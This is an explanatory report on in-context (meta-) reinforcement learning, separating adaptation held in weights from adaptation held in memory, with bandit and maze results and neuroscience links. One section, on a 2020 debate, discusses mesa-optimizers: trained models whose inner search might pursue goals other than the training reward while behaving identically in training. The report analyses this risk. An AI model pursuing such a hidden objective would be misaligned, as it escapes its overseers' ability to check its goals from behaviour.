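# In-context adaptation versus weight change in recurrent and meta-learned reinforcement learning agents

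## Agents that adapt while their weights stay fixed

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward, and a training algorithm changes the agent so that it collects more reward later. In modern systems the agent is usually a neural network, and the algorithm changes its weights (written θ), the trained parameters that determine its output for a given input. Most agents stop improving when training ends and their weights are fixed. Since 2016, however, several groups have trained networks that can still get better at an unfamiliar task within a few dozen or a few hundred steps, without any change to their weights. These networks improve by updating their memory of what they have observed, done and earned so far. This effect is called meta-reinforcement learning or, more recently, in-context reinforcement learning.

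"Learning" and "a new policy" are hard to define for agents that can adapt while their weights stay fixed. When such an agent behaves differently after an hour in a new environment, either an update has changed its weights or only the contents of its memory have changed. The difference matters in practice because clearing the memory erases what the agent stored there but leaves its weights unchanged.

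### Tasks, policies and memory

Researchers usually describe a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP specifies the possible states and actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the reward for taking that action in that state. It also specifies where an episode can start, how many steps it lasts, and how much later rewards are discounted. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) uses a racing game as an example. The state includes the image of the track and the car's speed, the actions are steering, accelerating and braking, and the reward is one at the finish line and zero everywhere else.

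A policy gives the probability of each action a in each state s, written π(a | s; θ) for a network with weights θ. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards in an episode, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. In the racing game, a γ below 1 makes an early finish worth more than a late one. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for the weights with the highest expected return.

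A policy of this form has no memory, so it gives the same action probabilities whenever a state recurs, whatever happened in between. This matters little for a single task on which the agent has trained at length, because in an MDP the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. It becomes a problem when the agent faces one of many possible MDPs and does not know which, because the history then contains information about the MDP that the current state lacks.

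Recurrent networks and transformers can both use those clues. A recurrent network carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state h, from one step to the next: hₜ₊₁ = f(hₜ, xₜ; θ), where xₜ is the latest input and θ is the network's weights. The action probabilities depend on h and therefore on the past. The two common variants, the LSTM and the GRU, have trained gates that control how much of the old hidden state is kept at each step. A transformer computes its next action directly from a record of past observations, actions and rewards, up to some maximum length. This record is its context. Hidden state and context serve the same purpose, so this report calls both the memory state, meaning everything the agent carries from step to step other than its weights.

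Training a network to adapt involves two loops that run at very different speeds. In the outer loop, a reinforcement learning algorithm slowly changes the agent's weights over a long series of tasks. In the inner loop, the agent adapts quickly to one task. Hoppmann and Scholz divide the field by how the inner loop works. In gradient-based methods, the best known of which is MAML (Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning), the inner loop also changes the weights, using a few training steps on the new task from a starting point that the outer loop has prepared. In memory-based methods, the network runs forward and only its memory state changes. RL² is the earliest landmark they name among the memory-based methods.

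### RL² step by step

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, treated the learning algorithm as something to learn. The name stands for fast reinforcement learning via slow reinforcement learning.

1. The training program draws an MDP at random from a distribution over tasks and sets the network's hidden state to its starting value.
2. At every step the network receives the current state, its own last action, the reward which that action brought, and a termination flag that equals 1 if the episode has just ended and 0 otherwise. From these and the old hidden state it computes a new hidden state and the probabilities of the next action.
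3. When an episode ends, the environment goes back to a fresh starting state. The task stays the same, and the network keeps its hidden state.
4. After n episodes the agent's time in this task is over. The program clears the hidden state and draws another MDP.
5. A standard algorithm, Trust Region Policy Optimization, adjusts the weights so as to raise the expected reward over all n episodes together.

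Duan and colleagues call the n episodes a "trial". Other papers use that word for a single choice, so "lifetime" is the safer term for all the episodes an agent spends in one task while keeping its memory. The outer loop maximises E[Σₜ γᵗrₜ], where the sum runs over every step of the lifetime and the expectation is over the sampled task and chance events within it.

This objective rewards early exploration, even without an explicit term for it, because the sum includes what the agent later earns by using what it learned. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) built a task in which this trade-off can be worked out by hand. It is a multi-armed bandit, in which the agent repeatedly pulls one of several arms, each with its own unknown payout. There are eleven arms, and each lifetime lasts five pulls. One of the ten ordinary arms pays 5 and the other nine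 pay 1, and the arm that pays 5 changes from lifetime to lifetime. The eleventh arm pays between 0.1 and 1, and the exact amount reveals which arm pays 5.

On the first pull, an ordinary arm has an expected payout of 1.4 and the eleventh arm has one of 0.55, so an ordinary arm is the better choice if only one pull counts. Over five pulls, it is better to start with the eleventh arm. An agent that uses this first pull to identify the good arm and then pulls the good arm four times can expect 0.55 + 4 × 5 = 20.55, before discounting. An agent that tries the ordinary arms in turn until it finds the good one can expect 11. The network of Wang and colleagues learned the better strategy, sampling the eleventh arm once and then going straight to the arm that paid 5.

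A plan to explore depends on the agent's memory as much as on its objective. If the program cleared the hidden state after each pull, the agent would lose the information before it could use it, and the reward it gave up to get that information would be wasted. For the same reason, exploration should fade towards the end of a lifetime, when few pulls remain in which to benefit from a discovery.

### How good the learned algorithm was

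Bandit problems have a long mathematical history, so they allow a fair comparison between learned and designed algorithms. The strictest comparison is with the Gittins index, which is computed separately for each arm. An arm's index is the guaranteed payment per pull that would be just as attractive as the chance to keep playing that arm. Always pulling the arm with the highest index is optimal when play never ends and later rewards are discounted. UCB1 and Thompson sampling are simpler methods. UCB1 adds a bonus to each arm's estimated payout, with larger bonuses for arms it has tried less often, and pulls the arm with the highest total. Thompson sampling draws a possible payout for each arm from a probability distribution based on the results so far, and pulls the arm with the highest draw.

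Duan and colleagues trained GRU networks on bandits whose arms gave a reward of 1 or 0, with each arm's probability of giving 1 drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They then measured the mean total reward on 1,000 problems.

| Arms | Pulls | Random | Thompson sampling | UCB1 | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
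| 50 | 100 | 49.8 | 64.5 | 84.3 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 10 | 500 | 249.0 | 429.5 | 437.1 | 437.8 | 432.5 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

With 10 arms and 100 pulls, the learned algorithm scored slightly higher than the Gittins index, 83.5 to 82.8. This is consistent with the proof that the index is optimal, because the proof assumes an infinite horizon, Duan and colleagues had to approximate the index, and the network had trained on episodes of exactly 100 pulls. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the learned algorithm scored 438.9, clearly below the index's 463.7 and also below UCB1.

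Such a shortfall could arise because a GRU of 256 units cannot keep track of 50 arms over 500 pulls, or because the outer loop failed to find weights that would make it do so. To separate these explanations, Duan and colleagues trained the same architecture by supervised learning to imitate the choices of the Gittins strategy. On new problems the imitator did as well as the Gittins index itself, so the network was capable of the better algorithm and the outer loop had failed to find it.

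The result is consistent with theory. The Bayes-optimal policy is the best possible policy for an agent that knows the distribution of tasks but nothing about which one it faces. According to *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023), a meta-trained recurrent network approximates that policy if the network is expressive enough and the optimisation finds the global optimum. The imitation test suggests that the optimisation did not find the global optimum in the hardest bandit. The theorem describes the result of perfect training, and actual training falls somewhat short of that, so a trained agent described as a Bayes-optimal learner may only approximate one.

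RL² also struggled with longer lifetimes when actions had consequences beyond the immediate reward. On random MDPs with ten states and five actions, it scored 156.2 over ten episodes, while the best designed algorithm scored 150.2. Over a hundred episodes, RL² scored 1,913.7 and the best designed algorithm 1,973.9. Duan and colleagues think RL² did better over ten episodes because it started exploiting sooner, since ten episodes are too few to explore such an MDP properly and the outer loop had trained the agent to act within that limit.

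Their last experiment put the agent in small mazes, which it saw only as images, with two episodes per lifetime to find a target. On mazes generated separately from those in training, successful paths averaged 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second. With five episodes per lifetime, paths lengthened slightly after the second, to 43.9 steps by the fifth. The agent used what it had found in the first episode and kept most of the benefit, but it did not improve further beyond the lifetime length it had trained on. In some mazes it seemed to forget where the target was and searched from scratch in the second episode. These figures come from the best training run, and results varied greatly with the random initial weights.

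### The same idea at DeepMind

Wang and colleagues independently developed almost the same set-up at the same time. They used an LSTM, fed it the last action and reward, and trained it with a different standard algorithm, advantage actor-critic. They traced the idea to supervised learning, where Hochreiter and colleagues had shown in 2001 that a recurrent network with fixed weights can improve at a new task if it is given the correct answer to the previous question. Replacing the correct answer with the reward adapted this method to reinforcement learning.

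When Wang and colleagues removed the reward input from their bandit agents and changed nothing else, performance fell to chance. During testing, they also set the outer loop's learning rate to zero so the weights could not change. Together, these checks show that the agents adapt through their hidden state and need the reward input to do so.

Duan and colleagues had mostly used tasks with little structure, while Wang and colleagues focused more on training tasks that share a pattern. In one set of two-armed bandits, the payout chances always added up to one, so an unrewarded pull on the left arm was evidence that the right arm was better. Agents trained on these bandits did better on them than agents trained on bandits with unrelated arms, but did worse when the arms were unrelated. The outer loop had thus produced a learning algorithm that assumed the two payout chances were linked. This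 assumption carried over to some new bandits, since agents trained only with payout chances of 0.25 and 0.75 also did well when the chances could take any values that added up to one.

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) later applied the approach to neuroscience experiments, again with the weights frozen at test. In one simulation, the payout probabilities of two arms stayed fixed at first and then began to flip every 25 choices. Like people who do this task, the network updated its estimates faster in the volatile periods. The learning rate that best described its choices rose and fell with the task's volatility, and was orders of magnitude larger than the rate of 0.00005 that the outer loop had used to change the weights.

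The two-step task is a harder test. The agent first picks one of two actions, each of which leads to a different "common" state with probability 0.8 and otherwise to the other action's common state. One state gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and these probabilities occasionally swap. Model-free and model-based learners choose differently after an uncommon transition leads to a reward. A model-free learner, which strengthens whatever preceded a reward, will repeat its first action. A model-based learner, which takes account of where actions lead, will switch, because the other action is more likely to reach the state that was just rewarded. Wang and colleagues trained the network for 10,000 episodes of 100 choices, froze its weights, and tested it on 300 more episodes. It switched, as a model-based learner would, although the outer loop that had trained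 it was model-free.

In 2016 Wang and colleagues cautioned that this pattern does not prove the network plans, because a model-free learner with a suitable representation of the task can produce it too. They suspected that their own network worked this way. The 2018 paper gives stronger evidence of planning. Its analysis looks several choices back, which rules out one model-free explanation, and the network's prediction errors closely matched those of a model-based algorithm (r² = 0.89), with no trace of the component unique to a model-free one. However, the transition probabilities were the same in every training episode, so the weights could store them, leaving the memory state to track little more than which of the two states was currently yielding reward. Doing well on this task therefore requires much less than learning a model of an unfamiliar environment.

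Harlow's task comes closer to new learning. In 1949 the psychologist Harry Harlow showed monkeys two unfamiliar objects, one of which always hid food. After six choices he replaced both objects. After long practice, the monkeys needed only one choice, right or wrong, to know which object to pick for the rest of the round. In the simulated version, the agent saw two photographs and turned its gaze towards one. At test, the weights were frozen and the photographs had never appeared in training. The successful networks chose at chance the first time and almost perfectly from the second choice on. They did equally well when the unrewarded photograph was new each time, so they did not depend on the pair staying the same.

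Only 14 of the 50 networks in the 2018 study reached the maximum score, and the published learning curve averages those 14. In the 2016 version, 26% of training runs with a single LSTM reached the maximum, as did 43% of runs with two stacked LSTMs. The curve therefore shows what this kind of training can produce, but it is little evidence of how an average run will perform. The result also calls for care because, although the photographs were new to the agent, the rule that exactly one of two pictures earns a reward had held in every round it had played.

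### Dopamine and the prefrontal cortex

The purpose of the simulations was to explore a hypothesis about the brain. In the standard account, bursts of the neurotransmitter dopamine signal a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected, and this signal strengthens or weakens connections between neurons. Two sets of findings fit this account poorly. First, neurons in the prefrontal cortex track recent choices, recent rewards and the current value of options, as if a complete learning algorithm were running in their activity. Second, dopamine signals reflect knowledge of how a task works, which simply strengthening rewarded actions cannot provide.

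Wang and colleagues proposed in 2018 that dopamine slowly adjusts the connections of a recurrent network made up of the prefrontal cortex and two structures connected to it, the basal ganglia and the thalamus. Because people and animals face a stream of related tasks, this slow process shapes the network until its activity implements a second, faster learning algorithm. Synapses correspond to an agent's weights, and neural activity corresponds to its memory state. In this account, dopamine is sensitive to task structure because the predictions used to compute prediction errors come from the prefrontal network, which has learned that structure.

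One of the six simulations modelled an experiment by Stopper and colleagues, in which rats chose between a lever that always gave a small reward and a lever that sometimes gave a large one. Suppressing dopamine when a lever gave a reward made the rats choose that lever less. Wang and colleagues gave their network the prediction error as an input, lowered this input at the corresponding moments, and obtained a comparable shift in choices with every weight frozen. The rats' behaviour alone is therefore not enough to determine whether suppressing dopamine weakened a synapse or changed ongoing activity.

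The simulation shows that activity alone could produce the effect, but not that it does so in rats. The 2018 paper contains no new animal data, but it makes testable predictions. Disturbing dopamine signals during the initial training should prevent model-based behaviour from emerging, and silencing the prefrontal cortex should remove information about the task from the dopamine signal. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) cites later support from Hattori and colleagues, who tested the hypothesis in mice.

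### From hidden state to context

A hidden state has a fixed size, and everything the agent may need later must fit into it. Most later agents drop this restriction. In *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that the early systems used recurrent networks, but most of those they survey use a causal transformer, in which each position in the record can draw only on earlier positions. These include algorithm distillation, the 2023 method whose inventors coined the term "in-context reinforcement learning", and DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, AdA. Moeini and colleagues write the policy of such an agent as π(a | Sₜ, Cₜ; θ), where Sₜ is the current state and Cₜ is the context. The weights θ stay fixed while the context grows, and the agent should do better as relevant experience accumulates in the context.

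Transformers offer better memory, but their computing time rises with the square of the input length, which is a burden when the record spans many episodes. Some groups have therefore turned to state space models, whose computing time rises only in proportion to length. Training is also less stable when the outer loop uses reinforcement learning on a long-context transformer, and Moeini and colleagues list several remedies, such as training with several discount factors at once. Many groups avoid this instability by replacing reinforcement learning in the outer loop with training the transformer to predict actions in stored records, such as the complete training histories of other reinforcement learning agents.

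The change of architecture also affects what an agent's memory can contain. An RL² agent fills its hidden state by acting, whereas a context is a list of observations, actions and rewards, to which an experimenter can add steps the agent never took. Several methods in the survey use this to start a new task with a recording of an expert. Their performance can drop sharply when the recording comes from a mediocre player instead, even though the weights are the same.

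## What "the policy" can refer to

Two copies of a transformer agent with the same weights can act differently if one starts with a recording of an expert in its context and the other with a recording of a mediocre player. The copies have the same policy if "policy" means the rule that turns everything the agent has experienced into its next action, but different policies if it means the way an agent would act right now. Some authors use the word in the first sense and others in the second. People who report that an agent "changed its policy" may also mean that it has begun to learn from experience in a different way. Each of these three meanings corresponds to a function with its own formula.

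### History policy, momentary policy and adaptation rule

The history Hₜ = (o₀, a₀, r₀, o₁, a₁, r₁, …, oₜ) contains every observation o, action a and reward r in the current lifetime before the agent chooses action aₜ.

The history policy, π_θ(a | Hₜ), gives the probability of each action after every possible history. *Where Do Heuristics Come From?* (Binz and Endres, 2019) describes a recurrent bandit agent this way. The agent's GRU estimates the future reward for each action, Q_θ(Hₜ, a), and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. These estimates depend on the entire history, while the weights θ stay constant after training.

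The momentary policy, π_θ(a | o, m), gives the action probabilities for each observation o the agent might receive now, with the memory state m fixed at its current value.

The adaptation rule, m′ = f_θ(m, o, a, r), gives the next memory state m′ from the present one and the latest step.

The history policy combines the other two functions. Applying f_θ once for each past step, starting from the initial memory state m₀, produces the current memory state mₜ, and then π_θ(a | Hₜ) = π_θ(a | oₜ, mₜ). If the weights stay fixed for the whole lifetime, so do the history policy and the adaptation rule. Only the memory state changes, and the momentary policy changes with it. A weight update can change all three functions at once.

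For a transformer, f_θ appends the latest step to the context whatever the weights are, so it is uninformative on its own. The weights matter only when the network computes an action from the context. A comparison of two agents' adaptation rules therefore has to cover how the same experience changes their momentary policies, as well as how they store it.

### A worked example

A two-armed bandit illustrates the difference. Each arm gives a reward of 1 (a win) with some unknown probability and otherwise 0 (a loss). The agent begins with a uniform prior for each arm, Beta(1,1), under which every win probability between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. After w wins and l losses on an arm, the updated distribution, or posterior, is Beta(1 + w, 1 + l), with mean (1 + w) / (2 + w + l). The agent pulls the arm with the higher posterior mean and tosses a coin if the means are equal.

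The agent's memory state m consists of four counts, the wins and losses on each arm. A bandit's observation never changes, so the momentary policy is just a probability for each arm. Suppose arm A has won twice without losing, arm B has won once and lost once, and arm A then loses three times in a row.

| Latest event | A: wins, losses | B: wins, losses | Mean of A | Mean of B | Next pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
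| Start of the example | 2, 0 | 1, 1 | 3/4 | 2/4 | A |
| A loses | 2, 1 | 1, 1 | 3/5 | 2/4 | A |
| A loses | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 3/6 | 2/4 | A or B, by coin toss |
| A loses | 2, 3 | 1, 1 | 3/7 | 2/4 | B |

The momentary policy has changed from "pull A" to "pull B", but the history policy is the same. Before the agent's first pull, that function already specified arm A for the history in the first row and arm B for the history in the last.

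The adaptation rule is unchanged too, since it always adds 1 to one of the counts. But the agent responds less to each new result as evidence builds up. The first loss in the table lowers the mean of A by 0.15, from 3/4 to 3/5. If A had won twenty times without losing, one loss would lower its mean by only about 0.04, from 21/22 to 21/23. An observer who measured the agent's reaction to a loss early and late in a lifetime would find two different learning rates, even though the rule is the same.

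### Why the best fixed policy depends on history

To perform well when the agent does not know its task, a fixed policy has to produce behaviour that looks like learning. Suppose one of two arms, chosen at random, gives a reward of 1 on every pull, and the other always gives 0. The agent has ten pulls. A policy without memory earns 5 on average, whatever probabilities it gives the arms. A policy that repeats an arm after a reward and otherwise switches earns 9.5 on average, because it has an even chance of a reward on the first pull and is certain of one on each of the other nine. The second policy does better because it uses the history of pulls and rewards, although both policies stay fixed throughout.

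This situation is called a partially observed Markov decision process, or POMDP. The full state consists of what the agent can see plus the identity of the task, which is hidden. Binz and Endres note that their recurrent network can be described both as a learned reinforcement learning algorithm that runs in the network's activations and as a policy for a POMDP in which the task is hidden.

Mathematicians had solved such problems in principle long before anyone trained recurrent agents. Duff and Barto's *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems* traces the solution to work by Bellman and Kalaba in 1959. Their method replaces the state with a "hyperstate", which pairs the visible state with a summary of what past experience implies about the unknown parts of the environment.

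Duff and Barto illustrate this with an environment with two states and two actions. Each action either leaves the environment in its present state or moves it to the other, with unknown probability. The four combinations of state and action give four unknown probabilities, and the agent keeps a Beta distribution for each. The hyperstate is the visible state together with the eight numbers that define these distributions. Every transition adds 1 to one of the eight numbers. The next hyperstate depends only on the current hyperstate and the action, so the problem is an ordinary MDP with a larger set of states. A policy that reacts only to the current hyperstate can therefore be optimal.

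In this report's terms, the summary of past experience is the memory state, and Bayes' rule is the adaptation rule. The optimal agent keeps updating its beliefs while its history policy stays fixed.

In his dissertation on this approach, *Optimal learning*, Duff (2002) defines optimal learning as the behaviour with the highest expected total reward over the agent's entire interaction with an uncertain world. He calls the search for it a "meta-problem", since what counts as optimal depends on the distribution of environments the agent is likely to meet. The outer loop of RL² pursues essentially the same goal. Exact solutions are infeasible for all but small problems because the number of hyperstates grows exponentially with the planning horizon, so Duff looked for approximations. In one, the policy was a finite-state machine with random transitions, which he improved by following a gradient.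 Like a recurrent network, such a machine has a memory that changes during use while its parameters stay fixed.

The agent in the worked example uses Bayes' rule correctly but is not optimal. It acts as if the posterior means were the true win probabilities, a shortcut known as certainty equivalence, and so ignores what it might learn from a pull. Suppose arm A has 10 wins and 9 losses, the agent has never tried arm B, and two pulls remain. The mean of A is 11/21, or about 0.524, and the mean of B is 0.5, so the agent pulls A. Its expected total is 1.048. Pulling B first and then choosing the arm with the higher mean gives 1.095, because a win on B would raise its mean to 2/3, while after a loss the agent could go back to A. Duff and Barto warn that an agent using certainty equivalence can keep choosing the wrong action indefinitely, since it may never gather the evidence that would correct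 it.

### An agent that updates its weights is a fixed function too

The argument also runs in the other direction. Take an agent with no memory state whose weights change after every step by a fixed update rule U:

θₜ₊₁ = U(θₜ, oₜ, aₜ, rₜ, oₜ₊₁).

Anyone who knows the initial weights θ₀, U and the history can compute the weights θ₁ through θₜ. The probability of the next action, π(a | oₜ; θₜ), is therefore a function of the history alone, and θ₀ and U fix that function from the start. If the update uses random numbers, one can treat them as an extra input or average over the values compatible with the history. Either way, an agent that learns by changing its weights also has a fixed history policy.

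A simple learner on the same bandit shows how close the two cases are. It keeps one estimate per arm, starting at 0.5, and after each pull moves that arm's estimate a tenth of the way towards the reward. Two wins bring the estimate for A to 0.595. A win followed by a loss brings the estimate for B to 0.495. If A then loses twice, its estimate falls to 0.536 and then to 0.482, and the learner switches to B one loss earlier than the counting agent is certain to. The two agents have different history policies, but both policies are fixed. The learner's two estimates and the counting agent's four counts are all numbers that a fixed rule revises after every pull, although many programmers would call the estimates parameters and the counts memory.

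Whether "the agent" changed depends on what the term includes. If it means only the network with its current weights, a gradient update produces a different agent. If it also includes the program that performs the updates, the larger system has followed the same function throughout. The same is true of RL² training as a whole, since Trust Region Policy Optimization is a fixed rule that maps a record of earlier lifetimes to the next set of weights.

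This equivalence concerns how a system responds to its inputs. It does not specify where the system stores the effects of experience, which can matter a great deal to anyone managing the system. For example, copying only the weights to another machine transfers the effects of training but not the contents of the memory state. For such purposes, the most useful boundary is the one around the network, which separates its weights from its memory state.

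### When an agent counts as still learning

If every agent has an unchanging history policy, it is not obvious how an agent that is still learning differs from one that has finished. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) propose a formal answer in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*. They define an agent as a function λ from histories to action probabilities, which is exactly a history policy, and accept that there is "no real distinction between an agent and a policy". They therefore cannot define learning as a change in this function, so they define it by comparing the agent with a set of simpler agents, called a basis.

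A learning rule σ assigns a member of the basis to each history. A basis generates an agent λ if some learning rule reproduces the agent's behaviour, so that λ(H) = σ(H)(H) for every history H that can occur. The agent then acts as though it were switching between members of the basis as it gains experience. For a network that trains as it acts, the basis could contain one agent for each possible setting of the weights, and gradient descent would be the learning rule.

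In this sense, an agent has stopped learning if, after some possible history, it behaves like one particular member of the basis in every possible continuation. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025), which uses these definitions, describes such an agent as having permanently adopted one of the fixed base behaviours. If an agent never stops learning, Abel and colleagues call it a continual learning agent relative to the given basis.

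Abel and colleagues illustrate the idea with an environment that contains ten MDPs and switches between them at random, with probability 0.001 at each step. The agent sees its current state but not which MDP is active. They compared two agents that used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate of the value of each action in each state. One had a constant step size of 0.1, and the other had a step size that shrank to zero. Averaged over 250 runs, the agent with the constant step size, which kept adjusting its estimates, earned more reward. Abel and colleagues call this result unsurprising and use it to show what the definition covers. Any single policy in the basis becomes a poor choice once the active MDP changes, so the best agents have to keep switching between policies.

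Under the definition, whether a recurrent agent with frozen weights is still learning depends on which policies the basis contains. If the basis contains every history policy that the network could have under some setting of its weights, the agent is itself a member of the basis and stopped learning before its first step, which matches the common remark that its training is over. If the basis contains only policies without memory, the agent switches to another member whenever its momentary policy changes, and it may do so indefinitely. This second choice fits the observation that the agent is still improving.

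Abel and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions depend on the choice of basis. They prove that every agent has infinitely many bases over which one can regard it as searching, and that, under a mild condition, a problem that requires continual learning relative to one basis does not require it relative to some other. They argue that any definition of learning needs some reference object, and that in practice the agent's design determines one, such as the weights of a chosen network. This works well for an agent that stores what it learns in one place, but less well for a meta-trained agent, which has both weights and a memory state. Anyone who calls such an agent a learner still has to specify which of the two they are using as the reference.

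The definition is also strict about when an agent has stopped learning. Suppose the counting agent from the worked example plays for ever on two arms whose win probabilities differ and lie strictly between 0 and 1. Let the basis be "always pull A", "always pull B" and "always toss a coin". The agent will almost certainly settle on one arm, because the posterior mean of any arm it keeps pulling approaches that arm's true win probability, and it could alternate for ever only if both arms had the same win probability. But after any history, a long enough run of losses is still possible and would make the agent switch, so by the strict definition it never stops learning. Abel and colleagues mention a looser version in which the agent needs to settle only with high probability, and by that standard the counting agent does stop.

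Abel and colleagues prove that it is undecidable whether a given agent ever settles on a member of a given basis in a given environment, meaning that no algorithm answers this question correctly in every case. Some agents, such as the counting agent, are still easy to analyse, but an experimenter who watches an unfamiliar network for a finite time cannot establish in this strict sense that it has finished learning.

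### The argument over "emergent" learning algorithms

In 2020 people argued publicly online about which of these descriptions to use. Adam Scholl had published notes on an interview with the neuroscientist Matthew Botvinick and on the 2018 prefrontal cortex paper by Botvinick, Wang and others. Scholl wrote that a second learning algorithm had emerged inside a network without anyone intending it. A system with memory, a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains its weights, and a sequence of related tasks seemed to be enough to produce one. Scholl found this alarming. He thought the network was a fairly clear example of a mesa-optimizer, a trained model that itself runs a search or optimisation towards some objective. He also took the result as tentative evidence that training tends to produce such models.

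AI safety researchers worry about mesa-optimizers because the outer loop selects weights only by the reward they produce during training. A search inside the model could optimize for something other than that reward and still lead to the same behaviour on every training task. The difference might first appear in an unfamiliar situation.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that the finding followed from basic theory. The agent in these bandits does not know which arm is best, so the optimal policy has to track past rewards and act on them. He argued that, because reinforcement learning often finds near-optimal policies, a trained network that explores first and then exploits what it has found is the expected result and should not change anyone's views much. He compared it to a network that plays the video game Pong and moves the paddle according to where the ball is. In both cases,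 he argued, the policy conditions on its observations, and people had called the bandit agent's behavior learning only because bandits have long been used to test learning algorithms.

Scholl replied that several of the 2018 paper's authors had published on machine learning before, so unfamiliarity with the theory was unlikely to explain why they found the result striking. Duan and colleagues had also described RL² in similar terms, as a network that learns in its hidden activations. Shah granted that the neuroscientists' surprise counted against his claim that any reinforcement learning researcher would find the result obvious. He also accepted that "conditioning on observations" and "giving rise to a separate learning algorithm" were both reasonable descriptions, and agreed that the learning took place in the network's activations and not through changes to its weights. He still rejected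 the idea that the result should greatly change anyone's expectations.

The phrases "conditioning on observations" and "a learning algorithm" are largely compatible because they describe different things. The first describes the history policy, which stays fixed, and the second describes how the memory state and the momentary policy change under that fixed function. The theory of hyperstates supports both descriptions, since Duff's optimal learner is a fixed policy for an enlarged MDP.

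Shah makes a strong argument that some adaptation must occur if the task is hidden, the agent has memory and training succeeds. But theory does not guarantee that training will succeed. Most of the networks that Wang and colleagues trained on Harlow's task, for instance, missed the maximum score. How often ordinary training finds a good adaptation rule, and how good that rule is, are empirical questions that the experiments helped to answer. Theory also does not determine how the agent will behave on tasks outside the training distribution, where history policies that agree on every training task can act differently.

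Scholl's account is right that the rule a network uses to adapt can differ greatly from the algorithm that trained it, as the gap between the two learning rates in the volatile bandit task showed. An engineer therefore cannot assume that the agent's adaptation within a lifetime shares the properties of the outer algorithm. This is a good reason to study the adaptation rule directly, but it does not show that the network contains a search.

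### What behaviour reveals about a mesa-optimizer

Shah made a separate point about mesa-optimizers that holds however one describes the network. Whether a trained model runs a search depends on how its weights compute the history policy. Behavioural experiments show only parts of the resulting function, and very different computations can produce the same function.

For example, in a bandit with two arms and ten pulls, the optimal choice depends only on the wins and losses so far on each arm. An agent can face 715 combinations of these counts before a pull. One agent could store the optimal choice for each combination in a table and look it up. Another could search through the possible results of all remaining pulls before each choice and take the arm with the highest expected total reward. If they break ties the same way, the two agents make the same choice after every history, so a record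 of their choices could not show which one searches and which one uses the table.

A complete table is less plausible for larger problems, because a network of limited size cannot hold an entry for every situation. But the network could follow a simple rule instead of searching. For example, UCB1 handles a bandit with fifty arms by scoring each arm on its past results, without considering any sequence of future pulls. In Harlow's task, it is enough to stay with a picture that was rewarded and otherwise choose the other one, which is an even simpler rule.

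Scholl found it hard to imagine how the RL² agent could find its way through mazes without something that deserves to be called search, and he pointed to the signs of model-based planning in the two-step task. These cases suggest search or planning more strongly than the bandit tasks do. But a model-free learner can show the same signs in the two-step task, as Wang and colleagues had cautioned. The maze results are also inconclusive, because an agent could remember where it saw the target and follow learned habits for moving around corridors.

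Part of the disagreement was over the meaning of "search". If comparing the scores of several arms and taking the highest counts as search, UCB1 already qualifies. If any ability to learn quickly counts, every highly capable agent is a mesa-optimizer by definition, as Shah pointed out, and no experiment could provide evidence for or against this. On a narrower definition, which requires the model to generate alternatives and evaluate them against an objective, whether a given network is a mesa-optimizer is a factual question. Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote the paper that introduced the term, and his colleagues had listed RL² among the existing systems closest to being mesa-optimizers. Hubinger still agreed with Shah that the 2018 results were not evidence about the network's internal structure. Such evidence would have to come from the network's internal computations, or from tasks on which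 a search and a stored shortcut would lead to different actions.

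## Finding out whether a behaviour change is stored in weights or in memory

Experiments can establish where an agent stores the effects of experience, although a record of its choices cannot settle whether it runs a search. The experiments have to account for the agent's surroundings as well as its weights and memory state, because an agent that already has a good grip on an object has an easier task than one that is just starting.

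Four tests, applied in order, distinguish these possibilities. The table lists the expected results if the improvement is stored entirely in one place and the weights stay fixed during the tests.

| Test | Improvement in the weights | Improvement in the memory state | Improvement in the surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the weights before and after | They differ | They are identical | They are identical |
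| Reset the memory | Improvement stays | Improvement disappears, then returns with experience | Improvement stays |
| Change how the environment works, keep the memory | Performance drops and stays down | Performance drops, then recovers | Little change, unless the new environment is harder |
| Put in the memory from another lifetime | Little change | Behaviour shifts towards what suited the other lifetime | Little change |

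The weight comparison has to cover every trained parameter and anything else the program updates as it runs, such as running averages that rescale the inputs. (In an animal, nobody can compare every synapse, so experimenters block plasticity instead.) In a few agents, weights and memory are hard to separate. The agent in *METTA* (2026), for example, stores its memory in "fast weights" that change by gradient steps during an episode. If all the weights are identical, the history policy is the same as before, and only the memory or the surroundings can explain the improvement. If they differ, the difference may still be irrelevant. The experimenter can check by loading the old weights and running the agent on the same recorded history. If the improvement still appears, it did not need the update.

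The other three tests remove or falsify information in memory. A reset removes all of it. A changed environment makes some of it wrong, so the useful comparison is with the same agent entering that environment with an empty memory. Replacing the memory with one from another lifetime keeps it equally full and changes only its content, which makes this the most specific of the four tests.

### OpenAI's robot hand

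In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) studied a policy that manipulated a Rubik's cube with a five-fingered robot hand. They reset the policy's memory and changed its environment. Ordinary software computed the moves that would solve the puzzle, and the network had to carry them out by flipping the cube to bring another face to the top or rotating the top face by 90 degrees.

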